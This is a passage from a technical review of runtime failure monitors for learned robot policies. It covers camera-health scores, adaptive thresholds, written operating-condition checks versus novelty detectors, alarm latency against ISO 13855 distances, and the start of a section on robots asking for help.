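For driving, Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate twelve kinds of degradation from a single image, including haze, blur, glare and a blocked lens. If *sᵢ* is the severity of each kind, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is its weight, the camera's health is

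*H = Πᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^wᵢ*

The formula multiplies the terms, so one severe fault can lower the health score sharply even when everything else is fine. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84 and darkened image corners have a weight of 0.77. At a severity of 0.3, the blocked lens gives a score of 0.52 and the darkened corners give 0.76. Aher calls a camera healthy from 0.9 upwards and critical below 0.6, so only the camera with the blocked lens is critical.

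The estimated health was off by 0.064 on average. For the seven kinds of degradation that made an object detector fail, the warning came an average of 0.47 severity units before the failure, with a standard deviation of 0.25. That is almost half the scale, but the warning time depends on how fast the lens deteriorates. The network learned from artificially degraded driving photographs, so a robot maker would have to test it again on kitchen steam.

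Joint wear is hard to track during normal work, because an arm that carries cups one day and pans the next produces readings that are hard to compare. In *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities*, Mohanty, Dekarske and colleagues (2024) therefore have the robot repeat the same test movements, with the same load, after every 50 work cycles. They measure how far the gripper is from where it should be and predict when this error will reach a limit. In their model, the error grows faster under heavier loads and also varies randomly.

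Suppose the error is now 1 mm and the limit is 2 mm. If light loads add 0.0002 mm per cycle and heavy ones add 0.0004 mm, the arm can run about 5,000 more light cycles or 2,500 heavy ones before it reaches the limit. Mohanty and colleagues tested the method on two simulated fleets of 25 robots each. On a real arm, the test needs an independent measurement of the gripper's position, because a sensor on the motor may not detect play in the gears beyond it.

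### A monitor that keeps learning

Failure predictors can also go out of date. If drift makes successful rollouts score as high as failed ones, no threshold can separate them. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by updating a predictor for VLAs after every rollout. The method refits only the last layer of the predictor's network, using the outcome of each rollout, with a penalty that pulls the layer towards its original weights.

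Like Lekeufack and colleagues' rule, theirs corrects the alarm threshold τ as outcomes arrive. But it does so only after successful rollouts, so it controls false alarms instead of missed failures:

*τ ← τ + η(a − α)*

Here *a* is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if not, α is the target false-alarm rate of 10%, and η is 0.05. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. When the researchers updated the threshold after failures too, the false-alarm rate in one set of simulated tasks fell to 0.5%, but the detection rate dropped from 94% to 29%.

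In simulation, the overall false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% under compound drift, when the light dimmed and objects changed colour together. The rule limits only the long-run average, so the rate can still rise during periods like this.

The updated predictor ranked failures better than an unchanged copy in four of five simulated test sets, raising AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. In the tests of wear, AUROC rose by 0.03 and 0.05 in two sets where the gripper's fingers lost friction, but it did not rise in two sets where the arm moved only 70% as far as commanded. The wear appeared all at once rather than gradually.

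The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real, small SO-101 arms through the monitor. These runs involved a switch to another task or policy version, not ageing. After the switch, the average AUROC was 0.66 with updates and 0.54 without. The updates made no difference in the first ten runs, and on the original task, before any switch, they lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56. There were too few runs to measure a false-alarm rate near 10%.

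In all these tests, the monitor recorded alarms without stopping the robot, so the outcome was always available. Jadhav and colleagues also simulated stops that hide the outcome, and found that the missing outcomes did little harm to the last layer. They did not test the effect on the threshold.

*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists the drift of calibration, position estimates and clocks over long deployments among eight barriers to running large models on robots. Yet no published study appears to have followed a monitor for a learned policy through months of real wear. The tests above used artificial damage or recordings, so they give little idea of how many false alarms a monitor would raise in a year of ordinary use.

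### When the monitor accepts the damage

An adaptive monitor may come to treat a worn robot as normal. Suppose the threshold in Jadhav and colleagues' rule is 0.6, and a fogged lens raises the peak score of successful rollouts to 0.7. Three false alarms raise the threshold to 0.735, and the alarms stop. This is reasonable for a predictor of task failure, because the robot is still succeeding. But the lens may already be foggier than its written limit allows, and nobody will know until the robot starts dropping things.

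Comparing each score with a recent average has a similar effect. If the score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation per rollout and the reference is the average of the previous ten rollouts, the gap never exceeds about half a standard deviation, however thick the fog becomes. The model car that retrained itself when its prediction errors differed from their recent average could therefore miss slow wear.

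A monitor that adapts to harmless changes can learn a fault as normal if it mistakes the fault for one of those changes. Kermenov, Nabissi and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection and Concept Drift Adaptation for Dynamic Systems*, built a monitor for a factory arm that changes jobs several times a day. If one detector finds a new job, the whole monitor retrains. Otherwise, a second detector compares the joints' torque with a reference recording and reports a fault if they differ too much. The design assumes that faults never trigger the first detector. If a badly worn joint did trigger it, the monitor would learn that joint's torque as its new reference. The researchers tested the method by adding simulated faults to recordings from a real arm, which is weak evidence about how advanced wear would look.

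A fixed reference is the most direct safeguard. Luo and colleagues' network keeps learning, but the monitor always compares new images with the original ones, so it can still detect slow change. The penalty in Jadhav and colleagues' method protects less because its strength stays constant while evidence from new rollouts accumulates, and it doesn't limit the threshold. A maker could cap how far the threshold may move from its validated value, or run an unchanged copy of the monitor alongside the adaptive one.

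With a fixed reference, harmless changes also trigger the alarm. After the owner buys orange mugs, the alarm will keep going off until someone approves a new reference. The maker should give that approval, after tests with orange mugs, because an automatic update would bring back the original problem.

Scheduled checks don't depend on the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour. Besides testing the arm's accuracy, the robot could photograph a printed chart each morning and compare its sharpness with a picture taken at the factory. However, faults can go unnoticed between checks. In Hindy and colleagues' simulations of the taxiing aircraft over 1,000 iterations, scheduled maintenance alone allowed between 3.5 and 5.6 crashes on average, some within 45 iterations of a service. Repairs prompted by their monitors prevented all crashes, although servicing twice as often as faults occurred gave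 a lower average position error. The comparison favours the monitors, because the only faults were the two kinds they were built to detect. A regular test of the whole robot may be the only way to detect wear that nobody anticipated.

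## Written operating conditions versus learned novelty detectors

An adaptive monitor can learn to classify a fogged lens as normal, but a written limit on lens clarity stays as the maker set it. However, written conditions are hard to turn into something the robot can measure. For example, no sensor directly detects "a lit kitchen", even though an inspector would understand the phrase.

### From a stated condition to a runtime check

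Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with people. The corresponding check compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that its laser detects. In general, the maker has to choose an attribute, a sensor, a limit, a tolerance for error and a response. Three checks for the kitchen robot might be:

| Attribute | Sensor | Validated limit | Tolerance | Response |
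|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light level | Light sensor | At least 150 lux | May read 10% too high, so require 165 lux | Put down any object and wait |
| Weight of a mug | Force sensor in the wrist | At most 500 g | May be wrong by 50 g, so act above 450 g | Lower the mug to the counter |
| Object class | Camera and object detector | Ceramic mugs and plates | Same answer in three images, each with 90% confidence | Leave the object and tell the owner |

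The weight check would catch the 350 g mug with 300 g of water in it, even though the image looks familiar. But with this tolerance, a validated mug that weighs 470 g would also trigger the response.

The conditions have to be this specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a label such as "indoor operation" is too broad because it leaves out things that directly affect risk, such as payload, object class and distance to people. It also points out that tests with one gripper don't support using another, so before starting, the robot should compare its configuration with the one the maker tested.

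### A rule in temporal logic

Some conditions involve time. Signal temporal logic is a notation for writing them so that a program can check them, and Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, use it to control and monitor a robot arm. If *m* is the wrist sensor's reading in grams, the weight check for a mug could be

*G_[0,60] ( m > 450 ⇒ F_[0,2] ( m < 50 ) )*

*G* means "always", *F* means "eventually", the arrow means "implies" and the brackets give times in seconds. The formula requires that whenever the reading is above 450 g during the first minute, it falls below 50 g within two seconds. Another operator, *U* ("until"), could require the gripper to stay closed until the mug is over the rack.

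The notation also gives a margin, called robustness, which is positive if the robot satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. *F* takes the largest margin in its time window and *G* takes the smallest. For "A implies B", the margin is the larger of B's margin and the negative of A's. Suppose the reading is 650 g, so A's margin is 200 g. If the robot is still holding the mug two seconds later, B's margin is 50 − 650 = −600 g. The rule's margin is the larger of −200 g and −600 g, so the robot has violated the rule by 200 g. If the reading has fallen to 20 g, B's margin is 30 g and the robot has satisfied the rule.

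The robot could also satisfy the rule by dropping the mug, and a computer checking the rule exactly would not catch this. The maker would have to add that the gripper must be at counter height when the load disappears.

This rule can also take two seconds to produce a result. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to warn earlier, in which a model forecasts the next states and conformal prediction bounds the resulting margin.

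Torshizi and colleagues' system translates an instruction into temporal logic rules, then uses them to plan the arm's movements and monitor those movements as they happen. In 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, such as keeping out of an area or waiting, it finished without a violation in 80% of cases, compared with 20% for a version that expressed the requirements as costs. On a real UR3e arm, the rules raised this rate by up to 45 percentage points. These results reflect planning as well as monitoring, so they don't give a detection rate, and the system mostly uses conventional motion planning instead of a learned policy.

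Software for such checks already exists for ROS 2, a common framework for robot programs. Torens and colleagues used it to check their drone's height, speed, camera angle and position. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers monitoring and enforcement for ROS 2 actions, which are long-running tasks that a program can start and cancel.

### Are written checks really easier to trust?

An advantage of written checks is that people can trace, understand and test them. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) calls for each condition to have a unique identifier, a status, a criticality level, a scope and an owner. When the light check fails, the robot can report a reading of 140 lux against a minimum of 165, and a technician can test the check with a dimmer switch. A technician can't tell from a novelty score of 40 which condition changed or how to test the detector.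 According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), developers can also formally verify rule-based techniques by mathematically proving properties of them.

A record of margins can also help with recovery. In one of Torshizi and colleagues' tests, a ketchup bottle kept a drawer from closing. The margin showed that the drawer had stopped at a fixed point, from which the planner could infer an obstruction. The system recovered in 11 of 20 trials with its recent history and 4 of 20 without it, although the history also contained images and joint positions.

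All this holds for the light check, which needs only a simple sensor. The object check depends on a learned detector, and so does the weight check, because a dinner plate may weigh 700 g and the robot has to identify the object to apply the right limit. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also points out that even a condition as basic as "the gripper is holding the object" needs an extra classifier or a handcrafted program, which can itself be brittle.

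A high confidence threshold gives limited protection against unfamiliar inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% probability. A kitchen detector that was never trained on soup bowls could likewise label one as a mug with 95% confidence three times in a row, which would satisfy the written check.

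Simpler sensors have limits. Ferreira and colleagues note that a laser can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a car that relied on a laser would have to stop for everything. Even the height check on Torens and colleagues' drone needed a terrain map, because satellite positioning doesn't give height above the ground.

Testing conditions one by one can also miss interactions. The robot may manage in dim light with a white mug and in bright light with a dark one, but not in dim light with a dark one. EASA's definition of the operational design domain, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. But testing every combination of ten conditions, even with each only at its two extremes, means covering 1,024 combinations.

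Some written checks still depend on a learned model. In Code-as-Monitor, a multimodal model writes the checking code, and Wan and colleagues point out that the system tests whether the code runs but not whether it checks what the task requires. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) describes out-of-domain states in writing, but a vision-language model judges whether the robot is in one. An inspector cannot tell from the description how the model will apply it.

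### Do learned detectors cover what nobody can list?

The argument for learned detectors is that developers often can't fully specify the operating conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that this is mostly why developers turn to machine learning. Nobody can list every pattern of steam, clutter and reflected light that might confuse the kitchen robot. Cheng and colleagues add that the domain of a complex system often exists only implicitly, in the data its developers collected.

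The list of operating conditions will be incomplete, but a learned detector won't necessarily fill the gaps. It can react only to differences that its features represent, and it treats rarity as a warning sign. Suppose the maker validated the robot down to 150 lux, but recorded only 1% of the familiar images in the evening. A threshold that rejects the most unusual 1% of those images could reject every evening image. The robot would then stop working at dusk, even though the detector's overall false-alarm rate on the familiar images would be only 1%.

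The training data may also extend beyond the written domain. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 training images for aircraft landing, found that only 64% lay within the stated range of positions and angles, and removed the rest. A detector trained on the full set could have learned to treat the out-of-range positions and angles as familiar.

### The kinds compared on one system

That study is about aviation, but it puts all the kinds of monitor on the same system. A small neural network had to find the runway in a single image taken during an approach. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors:

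- **Written conditions:** a check that the aircraft's distance, path and orientation lay within fixed limits.
- **Image statistics:** a check that brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges were within the usual range for the training images.
- **Internal features:** a check that the network's features resembled those from its correct detections.

On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network made an error in 20%. The percentages below follow from the study's published results.

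| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conditions | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected 21% of images at random would catch about 21% of the errors, so the written conditions and the image statistics did little better than chance. Only the internal features did clearly better. Dario and colleagues conclude from the combined result that the monitors complement each other, but three statistically independent monitors with these individual rates would together catch about 51% of errors, slightly more than the 48% caught here. The results on ordinary images therefore give little reason to think that each monitor is especially good at catching errors the others miss.

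For the written check, this isn't necessarily a fault, since the network may still find the runway outside the stated limits.

The differences were much clearer when the researchers altered the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time. The image statistics caught every error, while the internal features caught 6%. In the thickest fog, the image statistics caught 96% of errors but also rejected 94% of right answers. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the image statistics caught only 16% of errors.

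The written check could not detect these alterations because they left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged. The written domain excludes fog, but the dataset had no weather readings, so the researchers could not check for it. A kitchen robot has the same gap if its conditions require a clear lens but it cannot measure lens clarity.

None of the studies discussed here has a comparable result for a robot arm with a learned policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies precise, general specifications for monitoring complex robots as a goal for future research. The landing study's percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for robots in kitchens, but any robot can have the same gap between a written condition and a working check.

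### Written rules over learned features

Kapoor and colleagues combine the two approaches in a single rule. An engineer supplies reference images of a state, such as the gripper before it has grasped an object. The condition for that state holds if the current image's features are close enough to those of a reference image. Temporal logic links such conditions over time.

In three simulated manipulation tasks, this method averaged an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for logpZO and 0.75 for PCA with k-means. The researchers tuned its thresholds on labelled data, and a robot maker would need such data too. On recordings of real robots, it identified the order of the stages correctly in four of five episodes and failed in the fifth, where the stages looked alike. An engineer can read the structure of such a rule but cannot tell exactly why an image counts as close to the reference.

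Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, try to make a landing network's features easier to inspect. Their monitor checks whether the network has found enough task-relevant features, such as runway edges, and had an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. It addresses images that meet the written operating conditions but in which the network still finds too few of these features.

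### The four hard cases

| Case | Written checks | Learned novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Orange mug, loaded well | No alarm, since any colour is allowed | Possible false alarm |
| White mug, gripped badly and dropped | No alarm before the drop, unless a rule covers the grip | Probably no alarm before the drop |
| Sealed tin in the microwave | Alarm, if the robot recognises the tin or checks the request against its validated tasks | Possibly no alarm, since the scene may be familiar |
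| Slowly fogging lens | Alarm at the limit, if the robot can measure lens clarity | Alarm once the images are unusual enough |

The written checks do better on the orange mug and the tin, as long as the object detector works. The learned detector is most useful for the lens, especially if the maker didn't anticipate steam.

### When the monitors disagree

Torens and colleagues' drone accepts its person detector's output only if the checks on written limits and image statistics both pass. This is simple and cautious, but the false alarms from the two checks add up, as they did in the landing study. Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm before the robot stops would be worse, because the robot could then fail to stop for the tin if the image looked familiar. It makes more sense to give each kind of alarm its own response.

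If a written check fails, the robot should follow it even if the image looks familiar, because a low novelty score is not evidence that the maker tested the task. If the sensor behind the check might be faulty, it should be repaired rather than ignored.

If the written checks pass but the image is unfamiliar, the robot's response should depend on which sensor each check used. For example, steam on the lens makes the object check unreliable because it uses the same camera, so the robot should treat that result as unknown. The weight reading is still valid. The robot can put down what it is holding and take another image, or compare the object's shape with a depth reading.

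An orange mug would still be unfamiliar after all that, but the robot could continue with restrictions instead of stopping. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, argue that an automated vehicle should adapt its behaviour to its remaining capabilities, and may also need a separate, faster fallback for critical errors. The kitchen robot could likewise move slowly and keep the mug low over the counter. The maker would have to validate this restricted mode as well.

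Repeated disagreements between the written conditions and the novelty detector are also worth recording. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* suggests that novelty alarms can prompt developers to retrain the model and its detector and to revise the operational design domain. For example, if steam causes missed grasps, the maker can set a limit for it and add a sensor to measure it.

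## Whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent harm

A monitor can be right about a hazard and still raise its alarm too late for the robot to respond. Time-to-harm is the time between a hazard's onset and the moment when nothing can prevent the harm any longer. The robot has to complete its response before then:

*sensing + score window + computation + persistence check + communication + stopping < time-to-harm*

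- **Sensing** is the wait until a sensor registers the hazard. A camera running at 30 frames per second adds up to 0.03 seconds. A monitor that works only when the policy plans may have to wait half a second or more for the next action chunk.
- **The score window** is the period over which the monitor gathers evidence. The model car that compared its predictions with the next 15 steps needed 0.75 seconds for a complete score.
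- **Computation** turns the data into a score.
- **A persistence check** waits to see whether a high score lasts. Requiring three high frames in a row instead of one adds about 0.07 seconds at 30 frames per second.
- **Communication** carries the data to the monitor and the alarm to the motors, sometimes through a remote server.
- **Stopping** covers braking, or whatever else the robot has to do to make the situation safe.

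### How long the monitors take to compute

Xu and colleagues timed two monitors on an A6000 graphics processor. STAC, which compares batches of planned actions, took 1.45 seconds per step, while the density score logpZO took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds. They left STAC out of their hardware tests because it was too slow.

Agia and colleagues, who developed STAC, describe the computation it requires as negligible. The number of samples probably explains much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues drew 256 action chunks per step. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) drew 32 on an A800 processor and measured 0.22 seconds, including 0.07 seconds for the policy itself. Drawing fewer samples saves time but makes the score less reliable.

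ReAP is a monitor with two parts. A detector scores the current camera image, and a predictor estimates how the planned actions will change that image's features, then scores the result. Either part can raise an alarm. The detector took about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the policy's planning time.

Large language models are much slower. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to judge a video in Agia and colleagues' tests. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds to reason about a written description of a scene. Newer models may answer faster. RoboMeter, a vision-language model that estimates task progress, took only 0.11 seconds in Liu and colleagues' tests.

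The table shows the time each monitor adds and how far a person walks in that time at 1.6 metres per second. The A800 figures exclude the policy's own planning time.

| Monitor | Hardware | Added time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | A800 | Under 1 ms | Under 2 mm |
| logpZO | A800 | 10 ms | 2 cm |
| ReAP detector | A800 | 10 ms | 2 cm |
| ReAP predictor | A800 | 14 ms | 2 cm |
| Random network distillation | A800 | 16 ms | 3 cm |
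| ContactGuard | RTX 5090 | 19 ms | 3 cm |
| Bend of the path from noise to action | A800 | 21 ms | 3 cm |
| logpZO | A6000 | 33–40 ms | 5–6 cm |
| RoboMeter | A800 | 109 ms | 18 cm |
| STAC, 32 samples | A800 | 157 ms | 25 cm |
| FIPER | A800 | 158 ms | 25 cm |
| Foresight | H200 | 184 ms | 29 cm |
| STAC, 256 samples | A6000 | 1.45 s | 2.3 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, written description | Cloud | 3.1 s | 5 m |
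| GPT-4o, video | Cloud | 14 s | 22 m |
| GPT-4, written description | Cloud | 18.9 s | 30 m |

Most of these are average times on powerful processors, but a safety calculation must use the longest likely time on the robot's own computer. GPT-4's response time, for example, had a standard deviation of almost 4 seconds.

### A person walks towards the arm

ISO 13855 is the international standard for how far a safety sensor must be from the danger it guards against. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the main formula:

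*S = K × T + D + Z*

*S* is the required distance and *K* is the person's speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking or 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. *T* is the time from the sensor's response until the machine is safe. *D* allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it responds, and *Z* covers other factors such as measurement error.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, gives the example of a camera system above an industrial robot, where *T* is 0.3 seconds. If the system reliably detects only objects at least 70 mm across, it may miss an outstretched arm, so *D* is 850 mm. With *Z* at 120 mm, the required distance is 480 + 850 + 120 = 1,450 mm. A system that detects objects of 55 mm can recognise an upper arm, which reduces *D* to 388 mm and the total to 973 mm.

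Suppose the kitchen robot relied on a learned monitor instead. The computing times below are Xu and colleagues' and the other values are assumptions.

| Delay | logpZO | STAC, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Score window | 0.10 s | 0.50 s |
| Computation | 0.04 s | 1.45 s |
| Persistence check | 0.10 s | None |
| Communication | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Stopping | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
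| Total | 0.59 s | 2.30 s |

Someone who starts 2 metres from the arm's reach arrives in 1.25 seconds. The arm could stop in time with logpZO but not with STAC, because the person would cover 2.3 metres while the STAC score was being computed. With these totals as *T*, and the same *D* and *Z* as in the 70 mm example, the required distances are about 1.9 metres for logpZO and 4.7 metres for STAC.

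Even the shorter figure assumes too much about the monitor, because the standard's formula is for a sensor that reliably detects a test object of a stated size, and logpZO has no such specification. It reacts to unfamiliar features, and a person in the background may not change them enough to trigger an alarm. STAC reacts only if the person makes the policy's plans inconsistent. The robot therefore needs a dedicated sensor, such as a laser scanner, to detect people. A fast learned monitor could still slow the arm early as an additional precaution.

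The standard also covers only people aged 14 and over and doesn't consider running, jumping or falling. These limits matter in a home, where a child running at 3 metres per second would cover the same 2 metres in 0.67 seconds, leaving logpZO less than a tenth of a second to spare.

If the robot is moving towards the person, the required distance must also include how far the robot travels before it stops. Suppose it moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a halt over 0.2 seconds. It travels 5 cm before braking and another 5 cm while braking, which adds 10 cm to the required distance.

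### A mug slips from the gripper

ISO 13855 does not cover falling objects, so the maker has to work out the time-to-harm for a slipping mug separately. Suppose the grip still supports 80% of the mug's weight. The mug then accelerates downwards at about 2 m/s², a fifth of the acceleration in free fall. If it has 3 cm left to slide before it leaves the gripper, the robot has

*t = √(2 × 0.03 / 2) ≈ 0.17 seconds*

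Tightening the grip might help, though stopping the arm would not. If tightening takes 0.1 seconds, 0.07 seconds remain. The camera and communication delays from the previous example use 0.05 seconds of that, which leaves 0.02 seconds to compute the score and run any persistence check.

STAC and the large language models are far too slow, but *SAFE*, ReAP's detector and logpZO on the faster processor are quick enough in principle. However, *SAFE* uses features that the policy produces when it plans, and the mug may hit the floor before the next plan. ReAP's detector can examine every camera frame, but after 0.03 seconds the mug has slid only about 1 mm, which is hardly visible. By the time the slip is obvious in the image, it is probably too late to tighten the grip.

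A robot has a better chance of keeping hold of the mug if it reads a touch or force sensor hundreds of times per second and uses a simple rule to tighten its grip. Xu and colleagues also suggest adding sound or touch to speed up detection. Without such fast sensing, the monitor has to detect the bad grip before the robot lifts the mug. ContactGuard's prediction before contact and ReAP's check of planned actions could both help. The robot can also limit the harm from a late alarm by carrying the mug just above the counter, where a drop may do no damage.

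### Why "detection time" does not measure the delay

Papers on robot monitors often report a detection time, usually measured from the start of the rollout rather than the start of the hazard. Xu and colleagues average the time of the first alarm and compare it with how long a successful rollout takes. Liu and colleagues divide the alarm time by the rollout's length and count a missed failure as 1.

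If an alarm comes 10 seconds into each of two 20-second rollouts, the published measure gives both a detection time of 0.5, even if one alarm came much longer after the failure began. In one rollout, a mug might begin to slip at 9.9 seconds, 0.1 seconds before the alarm. In the other, the robot might begin lowering a plate in the wrong place at 4 seconds, 6 seconds before the alarm.

A monitor can also get a good detection time by raising alarms indiscriminately. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, Diff-DAgger, which scores uncertainty with a diffusion model's training objective, had the best detection time, 0.16. It caught 99% of failures, but its balanced accuracy of 0.53 implies that it also raised alarms in about 93% of successful rollouts.

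Training labels also affect how early an alarm comes. Liu and colleagues trained *SAFE*'s step-by-step detector first with every step of a failed rollout labelled as a failure, then with labels that rose gradually from 0 to 1. The gradual labels brought the average detection time forward from 0.93 to 0.64 but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69.

To measure the delay, someone has to mark when each failure began. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this by hand for 500 simulated rollouts from each of three VLAs. They marked the first frame in which the robot clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered, they marked that moment too.

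Their own detector first learns from unlabelled actions, treating inconsistent, very small or very large movements as rough signs of failure. It then selects the rollouts with the least certain predictions, and people label these frame by frame, covering 15% of the training rollouts. On unseen tasks, the better of its two versions distinguished failing steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91 for π0, compared with 0.77 for the better version of *SAFE*. The scores were 0.86 and 0.82 for π0-FAST, and 0.67 and 0.68 for OpenVLA.

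The human labels were essential. Without them, the rough signs alone gave an AUROC of 0.31 for π0, worse than chance. π0 often repeated the same failed grasp, and a detector that uses only movement data may classify those repeated motions as consistent.

At the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure. That is encouraging, but some alarms may still have come too late. If one alarm comes 6 seconds early and another 3 seconds late, the average is 1.5 seconds early, even though the second may be useless. The comparison also gives times as shares of rollout length instead of in seconds, and the start of a task failure isn't necessarily the start of a hazard.

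Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison, using a vision-language model to mark when each failure began. For OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came before the failure by an average of 8% of the rollout's length. Alarms from *SAFE*'s step-by-step detector came 5% late on the same measure, and FIPER's came 49% late. These averages leave out failures that the monitors missed. Failed rollouts lasted 535 steps, so a 5% delay is about 27 steps. At 20 steps per second, that would be 1.3 seconds, slightly longer than the person needs to walk 2 metres.

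In ReAP's tests on a real two-armed robot, the monitor recorded alarms without changing what the robot did. The results therefore don't show how much harm the alarms could have prevented.

### Fast detection, slow reasoning

A slow model can still be useful if a fast detector gives it time to think. Sinha and colleagues built a system of this kind, called AESOP, for drones:

1. A small language model turns a description of the scene into features and compares them with stored features from normal operation. This runs 20 times per second on a small onboard computer.
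2. If the scene is unusual, a larger language model decides whether the drone should continue or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing elsewhere.
3. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path from which every fallback remains possible.
4. When the answer arrives, the drone carries out the chosen option.

In the third step, the planner computes a separate path to each fallback but requires all the paths to share their first *K* steps. The drone follows this shared part while it waits for the answer. If the answer arrives within *K* steps, the drone can still reach any of the fallbacks. This requirement usually makes the drone slow down.

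In 500 simulated scenarios with *K* set to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the fallback the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's response time succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after the danger was clear succeeded in 15%. Sinha and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real drone, which could land on another box or hover in a holding area if its landing site was blocked.

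The guarantee depends on the model's answer arriving in time. A limit of 1.5 seconds would have been too short for both cloud models timed, which took 3.1 and 18.9 seconds on average. The guarantee also covers only whether the drone can reach the chosen fallback, not whether the choice is right. In a test with written air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 failed to choose a fallback for 11% of dangerous anomalies and chose one unnecessarily for 10% of harmless ones.

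In Sentinel, Agia and colleagues use the slow vision-language model to detect a lack of progress because they consider it less urgent than erratic movement. The delay is reasonable for a robot that stalls beside a chair, but a robot that smoothly lowers a plate to where the rack used to be is also failing to make progress, and the plate may break long before the model produces a result 14 seconds later. It would be safer for the kitchen robot to hold the plate over the counter whenever the fast detector gives an uncertain result, then put the plate down or continue once the slower model's result is available.

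### When stopping is dangerous

A drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air, and stopping can also be dangerous for a robot arm. If the arm freezes while holding a hot pan above someone's hand, the person is still in danger. If it freezes while holding a heavy pot at full stretch, its grip may gradually fail.

Braking hard can also cause harm. If a robot carrying a mug of hot soup at 0.5 metres per second stops in 0.1 seconds, it decelerates at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity, and the surface of the soup tilts by about 27 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, the soup rises about 2 cm at the front edge, before any sloshing. Stopping over 0.5 seconds reduces the rise to about 0.4 cm, but a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second comes 64 cm closer in the extra 0.4 seconds.

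The right response therefore depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. If its gripper is empty, it can brake as hard as the arm allows. If it is holding a mug of hot soup and nobody is close, it can slow down gently and put the mug on the counter. If a person is close, it may have to move the soup away from them before stopping.

ISO defines response time as ending when the machine has achieved the intended reduction in risk, which can happen while parts are still moving. If the robot needs 2 seconds to put a pan down safely, those 2 seconds count toward the response time, and the monitor has to raise its alarm that much earlier.

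## False alarms, requests for help and what they cost

A robot that has stopped safely and put its pan on the counter still needs someone to decide what happens next. That person's time is limited, so the maker has to work out how often the robot will ask for help and how often it will do so unnecessarily.

### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, a method that lets a language-model planner decide when to ask a person:

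1. The model receives a written list of the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples. It proposes four different next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The system asks the model which option is correct and records the probability it gives to each.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold set by conformal prediction.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. If the right option is missing, the person stops the robot.

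The threshold comes from calibration scenarios in which someone has marked the right option, and it limits how often the system leaves that option out. Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot has 19 such scenarios and accepts an error rate of 15%. By the same ranking argument as for alarms, the threshold is the third-lowest probability the model gave to a right option. Say it is 0.20, and there are three mugs on the counter.

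| Option | "Put the mug away" | "Put the white mug away" |
|---|---|---|
| Load the white mug | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Load the blue mug | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Load the orange mug | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Load the plate | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.08 | 0.03 |

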